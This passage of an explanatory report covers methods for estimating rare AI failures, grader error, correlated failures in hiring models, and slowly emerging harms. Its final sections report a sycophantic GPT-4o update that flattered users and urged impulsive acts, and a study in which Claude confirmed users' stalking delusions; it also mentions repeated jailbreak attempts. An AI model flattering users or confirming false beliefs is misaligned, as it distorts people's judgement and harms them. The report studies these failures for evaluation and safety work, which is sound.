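where F(x) is 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Q must give some chance to every failure that the real model can produce.

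Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and a deliberately less safe copy gives the same answer once in ten. In 500 samples, the copy will give it about 50 times. Each of these counts as only 1/1,000 of a failure, because the real model gives the answer 1,000 times less often. The estimated failure rate for the real model is therefore 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. In 500 tries, the real model itself would probably not have given the harmful answer.

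Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this idea on very small models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random strings and estimated how often a particular token would be the top prediction. They established the true rates, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, with more than 4 billion runs per model and type of string. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs.

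Their importance sampling favoured inputs that pushed the model towards the rare token. It did better than activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often they would produce the token. But importance sampling has to find some inputs that cause the failure. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly, and calls for methods that don't depend on finding an input that causes the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a new method to the same task, using a model's internal activations.

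Researchers have since moved to more realistic failures. Angell and colleagues made copies of models that were more likely to give harmful answers by adding a vector to their internal activations. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates of around one in 10,000. However, they checked against only 10,000 direct samples per request, which would contain about one failure at that rate. One of their estimates, five in a trillion, is too low for anyone to check directly.

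Kim and colleagues sampled risky prompts more often, rather than risky answers. They generated around 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers, and an algorithm learned which versions a model tended to get wrong. In the best case, this cut the number of runs needed by a factor of 156. The method also showed that two models, both more than 99.9% accurate on the same problem, had failure rates that differed by a factor of 2.4, which an ordinary benchmark would miss.

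Other methods use extrapolation. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, mixed the word probabilities of a model with those of a version that no longer refuses requests. They measured how often mixtures weighted heavily towards the unsafe version complied, then extended the trend to the original model. This identified the prompts with rare failures as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer runs.

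But the less safe version may fail in different ways. A comment on the post describes a hypothetical model that calls users a "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and a "numbskull" once in a million. If the less safe version's only insult is "numbskull", the trend will exclude the "buffoon" answers, and the estimated rate of insults will be about ten times too low.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the rates of rare failures by combining extrapolation with importance sampling. Training a model to avoid a failure shifts the probabilities of its words. Their method reverses this shift and continues past the starting point until the failure is common. In one example, a model that writes code for checking passwords very occasionally leaves a security hole. Two thousand ordinary runs typically contain no such failure, but the altered model produced 124 in 1,024 runs. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate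 was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. With about 1,000 graded runs, the method could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000.

That is good enough to be useful, but the models were small. The method also needs two versions of a model and the full word probabilities of both, which, for a closed model, usually only the developer has.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events from a model's answers alone. They break a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and so on for five steps, the last event has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. They studied runaway answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way. Because their prompts are artificial strings of words, the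 probabilities are good for comparing models but don't predict how often users will see the problem.

### Prompts that the test set lacks

The methods that forecast risk across prompts depend on test prompts that resemble real ones. If a rare but dangerous kind of prompt is missing from the test set, the straight-line forecast reflects only the milder prompts and can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined this problem in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. In one of their experiments, such prompts made up 0.32% of the total. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

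They also tested the forecast on real ChatGPT prompts that the dataset marks as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. This failure is minor, and the models had at most 32 billion parameters. For some other scores from the same collection of conversations, such as reply length, the forecast tended to be too high. Still, a developer can't assume that the 34% rate of underestimates in the earlier experiments holds for the method in general.

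Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. On toxic prompts, this cut the forecast's squared error to about a third and barely changed the model. A model can learn to score well on the measure used in training without becoming safer, so they recommend checking it afterwards with measurements that the training didn't use.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a failure. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the probability that Phi-4 would give harmful help was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. A test set with one version of each question would miss this. Replaying real conversations gives more natural wording, but it also loses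 precision when failures are very rare.

### Failures that come in clusters

The rule of three requires independent responses, but failures tend to cluster on particular inputs. Kim and colleagues found that 82% of one model's errors on a problem about coloured balls involved the fraction 2/7, though the model handled most other fractions well.

Repeating the same prompts is a poor substitute for testing more of them. If a tester runs each of 100 prompts ten times, all 1,000 responses may be free of failures. But if each prompt either always fails or never does, the repeats add no information. The failure could then affect 3% of all prompts, compared with 0.3% if the tester had used 1,000 different prompts.

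Clustering also matters after release, when an election, an epidemic or a new tax form leads many people to ask about the same thing at once. If a model gets one of these questions wrong, the error may affect hardly anyone for months and then reach a large part of a country in a week. The formula for the chance of at least one failure overstates that chance in a quiet week, and it doesn't show how many people will encounter the error at once.

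### The grader's own mistakes

Nobody can read 3 million responses, so developers use another language model to grade them. The grader makes two kinds of mistake. It catches only a share s of the real failures, and it wrongly flags a share f of the good responses. If the true failure rate is θ, the measured rate is

m = sθ + f(1 − θ)

When failures are rare, almost all responses are good, so even a tiny false-positive rate can inflate the measured failure rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which the true rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of good responses. The measured rate is 0.19%, and about half of the flagged items are false alarms. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the same grader would produce about nine correct flags and 1,000 false ones in a million responses.

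Solving the equation for θ gives a correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and set out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

θ = (m − f)/(s − f)

This works well if the tester knows s and f precisely. In the example with a true rate of 0.1%, a tester who knows only that f is between 0.05% and 0.15% will estimate that rate at anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.16%. Narrowing f even to that range takes roughly 15,000 good responses checked by hand.

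It's often easier to have people read everything the grader flags. They can read 1,009 responses and throw out the false alarms, but they can't read the other 999,000 to find the failures the grader missed.

A grader can miss many failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader for AI agents that handle customers' transactions, and estimated that it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that occurred. If a grader catches 20% of failures, 1,000 unflagged responses are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, five times the limit the rule of three would normally give. If it can't detect a certain kind of failure, a clean result puts no limit on how often that failure occurs, however many responses it grades. Medical reviewers face the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that they check how thoroughly researchers looked for side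 effects before trusting a trial that reports none.

### Many small harms or one disaster

Some rare failures do damage by adding up. Suppose a model gives a dangerously wrong dose of a common medicine in one of every 100,000 answers about it. No single mistake harms a society, but 100 million answers about the medicine would include about 1,000 mistakes. The total is roughly the failure rate times the number of answers, so even with an estimate that is off by a factor of three, a developer can judge whether to expect hundreds of mistakes or hundreds of thousands. The new sampling methods are well suited to this kind of failure, at least at rates down to about one in 100,000.

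Other failures would do severe harm even if they happened only once. An AI agent might disable a power grid, or a model might give someone the missing step for a weapon that kills thousands. For these failures, the chance of at least one matters more than the total number. To keep that chance below 1% over a billion responses, the failure rate has to be below one in 100 billion. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 300 billion responses without a failure.

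Attackers make the problem worse because they can keep trying. If a prompt works once in 10,000 attempts, someone who sends it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Jones and colleagues point out that an attacker may eventually succeed even if no single prompt works reliably.

Importance sampling works by producing many of the failures being studied. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that causing severe failures on purpose may be dangerous even during a test, so they prefer extrapolation. But extrapolation is least trustworthy at the very low failure rates that matter for a disaster.

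A harmful answer usually leads to disaster only if someone acts on it, gets hold of materials and avoids being caught, and each of these steps lowers the risk. An agent with direct access to a power grid could cause a disaster with fewer such steps. A developer can't show that the risk from such an agent is low enough by testing responses alone, and has to limit what the agent can do.

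## Errors shared by many systems at once

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same model in the same way, they reject the same people, and one in ten qualified applicants can't get a job with any of them.

A test of any one employer's system shows the same 10% rate of wrongful rejection whether the ten employers make independent mistakes or share a model. The total number of mistakes is also the same. If 1,000 qualified people apply to all ten employers, they receive about 1,000 wrongful rejections between them. When the mistakes are independent, about 650 people lose at least one chance, but all except one or two still have at least six left. With a shared model, 100 people lose all ten chances and the other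 900 lose none. The shared model does more harm because a first job offer is worth much more to most people than a seventh.

Partial overlap is enough to cause most of this harm. Suppose the ten systems all reject the same 2% of qualified applicants and make their other mistakes independently, so that each still rejects 10% overall. About 2% of qualified applicants are then rejected by every system, 200 million times the rate for fully independent systems.

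Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that share data or components. It can hurt the decision-makers as well as the people they judge.

### How a better tool can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms can both end up worse off when each chooses the more accurate of two hiring tools.

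1. Several candidates differ in their true value to an employer, but neither firm can see these values.
2. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate. But the two evaluators make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.
3. The firms hire one person each, in random order. Each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.
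4. Each firm wants the best hire for itself. Social welfare is the total value of the two hires.

Suppose one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are about equally ordinary, so each firm wants the best chance of hiring the excellent one. A human evaluator ranks her first 57.1% of the time and last 14.3%. The algorithm ranks her first 60.5% of the time and last 12.3%. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a firm's chances of hiring her are as follows.

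| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each has a 43.9% chance of hiring her, down from 44.2% when both use human evaluators. Both firms miss her whenever the algorithm ranks her last, which happens 12.3% of the time. With independent evaluators, the firms miss her only if both evaluators overlook her, which happens 11.6% of the time.

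Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a trap exists whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each list's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second then does better with an independent ranking than with a copy of its rival's. Second, the later firm must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because that leaves better candidates behind.

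Suppose an algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as the evaluators and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator. Once the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. Somewhere in between, the firm does equally well with either. At that point, if both firms use the algorithm, each does only as well as it would by switching to its own evaluator while its rival kept the algorithm. But a firm using its own evaluator does better when its rival uses one too, so both firms would gain by going back to evaluators. If the algorithm then gets very slightly better, each firm strictly prefers it, and both are still worse off than they would be with evaluators.

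The losses are small in the cases they calculated, about 4% in one example with three candidates. In the example above, the trap exists only when the algorithm ranks the excellent candidate first between about 59.2% and 61.7% of the time, and with any better algorithm both firms gain. Under some other assumptions about ranking errors, sharing a ranking does no harm or even helps. The theorem shows that an improvement for each firm on its own can leave all of them worse off, but not that real labour markets lose much this way.

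This loss can occur without any unusual event. The older worry about monoculture comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. Similarly, lenders who use similar credit models may all misjudge their borrowers when the economy changes. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who argued that converging methods of credit assessment had failed in this way. Traders who follow similar models can also all sell at the same time. The price then falls, which leads the models to recommend selling more. A bank that tests its model alone won't see this, because the price falls only when others sell too.

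### Measuring shared failure

Outcome homogenization means that the same people receive the bad outcome from every decision-maker more often than independent errors would produce. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) gave it a measure. If k systems have failure rates f₁ to fₖ, then

H = (observed share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Independent errors would produce an H of 1, and a higher value means that failures fall on the same people more often than chance would predict. For the ten employers with one model, H is 0.1/0.1¹⁰, or one billion. The ratio can be misleading without the failure rates, because they limit how high it can go. H can't exceed 2 for two systems that each fail half of all people, but it can reach 100 for two that each fail 1%.

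Bommasani and colleagues used this measure to test whether shared training data makes models fail the same people. They trained models to predict several facts about each person in American census records, such as whether she had a job or health insurance. The models for different facts learned either from the same people or from different people drawn from the same records. The researchers repeated this with two other datasets and with four types of model. Sharing the data raised H, with some exceptions, while the error rates stayed almost the same, so a tester who looked only at accuracy couldn't have detected the difference. On the census data, comparing racial groups would also have missed most of the effect, because H was close to 1 for groups and clearly higher for individuals.

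Sharing a model had mixed effects on shared failures. In tests on photographs of celebrities, classifiers trained from scratch had more failures in common than classifiers built on CLIP, a shared image model. The researchers had expected the opposite. In tests on text, where they could compare only groups, H, the measure of shared failures, was highest when they left the shared language model unchanged and trained only a final layer. So two products built on one model don't necessarily fail the same people, and how each company adapts the model affects how much their failures overlap.

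Those were laboratory models. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used records from 2020 to 2022 of how commercial services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others handled eleven datasets. Each task had three competing services. On every dataset, all three failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's published failure rates.

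| Task and dataset | Failure rates of the three services | All three fail | Expected if independent | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (AFNET) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 17.8% | 3.2% | 5.6 |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 4.9 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 |
| Sentiment of reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 |
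| Sentiment of reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3.0 |

A high H doesn't prove that the services share a blind spot, because any system may fail on a noisy recording or an ambiguous review. Toups and colleagues did not adjust for difficulty, because an example that is hard for one kind of judge may be easy for another. But they found that people could easily label the faces that all three services had misread.

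People share failures too. On photographs of skin disease, dermatologists' outcomes were even more alike than the models'. But only the models' outcomes were more alike for darker skin than for lighter skin.

When a service improved, it seldom did so on the cases that all three had failed. These cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but only 10% of the errors it did correct. Amazon's service corrected 303 errors on the WAIMAI reviews in one year, none of them on a review that both rivals had also got wrong.

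### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

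Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. If this trend continues, the models that buyers most want will also have the most overlap in their errors.

However, random choice is a fairly easy standard to beat. A well-written exam includes wrong answers that attract good students, and these may attract good models for the same reason. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The remedy depends on the cause, since changing the training data might not prevent mistakes that are naturally attractive.

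Shared errors also make models less reliable as graders of other models. A grader will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. In the leaderboard data, graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A developer that uses a rival's model to check its own model's answers can therefore still miss the errors that both models make.

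### Similar answers to open questions

Models may also give similar answers when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models to the same request scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. Two Alibaba models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

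Much of this similarity may come from the request itself. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Even these pairs had a median similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level that *Artificial Hivemind* treats as strong convergence. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

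In the original study's best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly replied that time is a river or a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues put a similar request to 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers included a river and 13.6% a weaver. Many less common ideas made up the rest. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the prompt made answers more diverse.

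Neither team collected answers from people, who may also favor river metaphors. But Kim and colleagues cite another 2025 study that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. Models therefore seem likely to be unusually alike, though the similarity scores exaggerate how much. A popular metaphor isn't an error, but convergence becomes a failure when users depend on variety, for example when a charity asks five models for independent ideas and they all give the same one. Convergence may also affect public opinion, but only over time.

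### Four million job applications

The best evidence on how shared systems affect people comes from hiring. Many American employers buy their screening software from the same few companies. By May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100 used one vendor, HireVue, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026). The researchers obtained records from another vendor, pymetrics, covering 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

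Applicants to these employers played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from other players. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers were unlikely to consider those applications further. The vendor reused each applicant's results for 330 days, so poor results from one session could count against a person at several companies.

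Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The comparison is rough because rejection rates differ between positions. But the researchers also calculated a baseline from the actual rates, and for every number of applications, the share of people rejected everywhere was higher than that baseline.

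For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejection by every employer was about as common as it would be if employers had decided independently. This suggests that the overlap at pymetrics came from its software. However, the economists had deliberately made the applicants equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent employers would reject some of the same people.

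The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52. People apply for far fewer jobs than that, however. When the researchers simulated applications to a realistic range of positions, people had to apply to 25 to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

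Averages across the vendor's clients also hid racial differences. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But for 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

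### Language models as recruiters

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested whether language models behave like the pymetrics models, which were narrow classifiers. They gave ten open models from different companies a vacancy and two candidates, and asked which candidate to interview. The tests covered 76 occupations and varied names and graduation dates to signal race, sex and age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If each model independently rejected half of the candidates, about 1.1% would be excluded.

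The study tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about skills and experience, which the models also seemed to have become better at judging. But a shared bias against older applicants also grew. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to them, and after post-training the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones.

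The 17.3% is therefore not an error rate, since a candidate who loses to a stronger rival nine times out of ten may have received nine correct decisions. The age gap is better evidence of a shared fault, because the researchers changed only the signals of age, race and sex, not the candidates' qualifications. The models were fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters, and were given lists of skills and jobs instead of full CVs.

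### The case for sharing

A shared model may be more accurate than separate ones. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants, while ten separate systems would each wrongly reject 10%. Sharing it removes 80% of the wrongful rejections, but 2% of qualified applicants are then rejected everywhere. Almost anyone would accept that tradeoff for film recommendations, but the choice is harder for jobs. A patient who will ask only one chatbot should want the most accurate one, since it makes no difference to her whether the others would give the same wrong answer.

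A shared model is also easier to repair, because one correction reaches everybody who depends on it. With ten separate systems, ten companies have to find the fault and pay to fix it. But someone has to notice the fault in the shared model first, and applicants rejected everywhere may have no successful application to compare with their rejections.

Applicants can even gain from monoculture on average. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which 60 applicants competed for one job at each of 30 firms. Thirty people found work however the firms ranked them. With one shared model, the favoured applicants could choose among offers from many firms, so those who found work got jobs they liked better than under any other arrangement. Applying widely also mattered less, which helps people who have little time to apply. Someone who applied to all 30 firms was about twice as likely to find work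 as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. The firms did worse with one shared model than with a mixture, and did best when they used the latest models from different companies.

In a separate simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a variety of language models. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. But if 60 people applied for 30 jobs, 30 would remain unemployed even if everyone got an interview. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) therefore examines who gets a job as well as who is considered for one.

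The same work discusses the philosopher Kathleen Creel's objection that the people a monoculture excludes could reasonably reject it if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce exclusion instead of shifting it onto others. When a single round of hiring has a fixed number of jobs, variety in how applicants are chosen can only shift exclusion, but over several rounds it can reduce the number of people who never get work. Suppose the same 60 people compete for 30 temporary jobs five times. About two of them will never get work if chance decides each round, compared with 30 if one unchanging model decides every round. The strongest case against monoculture in hiring is therefore that it may leave the same people unemployed for years, but the hiring studies above don't follow anyone long enough to show whether it does.

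### Training models to fail differently

A vendor might be able to keep the benefits of shared data while giving its clients models that make different mistakes. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study when this is possible. Let q be the chance that a newly trained model misjudges a particular person. If a vendor trains k models on k separate datasets, the chance that all of them misjudge that person is qᵏ. If q is 20% and k is 5, this is about 0.03%. The paper examines how close the vendor can get to qᵏ with only one dataset.

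Retraining models on the same sample won't fix errors caused by people missing from it. Suppose that a small group of qualified people makes up a share p of the population. A random sample of 1/p people will miss the group entirely about 37% of the time, leaving all k models without any evidence about it. To reduce that chance to 1%, the vendor needs about 4.6 times as much data, and for 0.01% it needs about 9.2 times as much. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the highest acceptable chance that every model fails the person.

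Other errors come from random choices made during training, and retraining can help with these. The proof uses replicable training procedures, which usually produce the same model from different samples of a population when given the same random seed. The remaining errors then depend mainly on the seed, so a vendor that uses a new seed for each client can make the chance of a shared failure fall exponentially with the number of models.

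These results concern yes-or-no classifiers, which are cheap to train many times. Hardly anyone could afford to train a frontier model ten times, so its developer would have to create variety later, for example in post-training. Bone and colleagues similarly suggest that companies build their own post-training datasets instead of all using the same public ones.

### Why one developer's test is not enough

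If ten systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, the share of applicants whom all ten wrongly reject could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Testing one system on more people gives a more precise estimate of its own error rate but doesn't narrow that range. To narrow it, a developer has to know which people the other systems reject.

A developer can easily get part of this information by running its rivals' public models on its own test questions before release and comparing the answers to each question. Kim and colleagues point out that public leaderboards already collect the necessary answers and could report how much models' errors overlap. The rule of three also applies here. If ten models each screen the same 3,000 qualified applicants and no applicant is rejected by all ten, the rate of shared failure is probably below 0.1%.

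That test still leaves out what employers do with the models. They add their own instructions, set their own cut-offs and sometimes have a person check the result, any of which can increase or reduce the overlap. To measure real outcomes, a researcher needs several employers' decisions about the same people and a way to match each person across the records. This was possible in the pymetrics study because one vendor had given every applicant an identification number. Linking records between vendors raises privacy problems. Totals for each group would be easier to share, but the census experiments show how much they can hide.

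The records would also have to show which model and version each employer used, or a researcher couldn't trace an overlap to its source. They would have to list everywhere a person had applied, because being rejected by two out of two employers means much less than being rejected by 20 out of 20. The hardest requirement is that someone would have to judge independently who was qualified, because otherwise a researcher couldn't tell whether ten employers shared a prejudice or were right to agree.

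No developer or employer has all this information, and none has much reason to collect it. An employer that fills its vacancies with good people loses little if the applicants it wrongly rejected can't find work elsewhere. Bone and colleagues therefore want central regulators to run standard audits that measure how closely different firms' biases match.

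## Harm that emerges only over time or in the aggregate

Even testers who compare every model on the market usually look at answers one at a time. They can miss harm that builds up over a thousand answers to the same person, or that arises when a million individually harmless answers all reach the same office.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it had offered in ChatGPT for almost a year, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

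OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

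Two changes that are harmless separately can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. Raising that weight to 30% cuts the lead to 0.1. Now suppose the weight stays at 20%, but a better memory makes the flattery more personal and increases its lead on the thumbs signal to 2.5 points. The candid answer still leads by 0.3. With both changes, it falls behind by 0.05, and training starts to favour flattery.

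OpenAI ran its usual checks before the launch. Its offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to stored prompts, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

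A small number of users then tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because training had just rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up, and a model that has learned to please people will do well in a test based on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

Experienced testers at OpenAI talk with each new model before launch, and a few reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, though none of them explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to these concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

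The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI announced several changes afterwards:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
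- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to the impressions of expert testers.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The flattery was obvious within three days, and a few hundred well-chosen prompts would probably have exposed it before the launch. The effects of months of flattery on a person would take longer to appear, and OpenAI withdrew the update before anybody could find out what they were.

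### Why approval is a poor guide to lasting effects

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. Users give a thumbs-up within seconds of an answer. Someone who leaves her job because a chatbot told her she was brave may regret it six months later, but her rating won't reflect that. Training on these ratings therefore rewards answers that please users at the time, regardless of later consequences. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, which requires some way of measuring it.

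Short tests also have a statistical handicap. Suppose a new version of a chatbot lowers its users' wellbeing by 0.05 points a week, on a scale where people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. A tester compares one group that has the new version with another that has the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of D points at the usual 95% confidence level, the number of people needed in each group is about

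n = 2 × (2.8 × 10 / D)²

After two weeks the difference is 0.1 points, and the tester needs about 157,000 people in each group. After a year the difference is 2.6 points, and about 230 people in each group are enough. The test runs 26 times as long but needs only 1/676 as many people, because the required group size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

The calculation assumes that the harm builds up steadily. People might tire of flattery after a month and stop listening to it, in which case the long test would find little more than the short one. A tester who records thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but never asks about wellbeing will miss the harm, however many people take part and however long the test runs.

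### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Transcripts of real use offer another way to look for lasting effects. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

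One example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade her that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts her view of reality. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above nature, even though that isn't what she values. Or she might ask it to write her letter to the council and then send it even though it doesn't express her opinion.

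A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could plausibly disempower the user. They rated each conversation's potential from none to severe, and looked separately for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user saying that she regretted sending a message.

| Type of distortion | What counts as severe | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it occurred |
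|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The model confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically hands moral judgements to the model | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health and about 5% of those about society and culture. The share was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations and so pulled down the overall rate. A developer that looked only at the overall rate would miss the higher rates in other subjects.

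Claude seldom made up facts in these conversations and more often agreed with what the user already believed. In one cluster of severe cases, people came to suspect that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as proof. In another cluster, users had Claude write every message to a romantic partner and sent the messages unchanged. Some later wrote that "it wasn't me". Users usually asked for this help, and distorted beliefs tended to grow as a conversation went on. A test that scores only the first reply would miss much of that growth.

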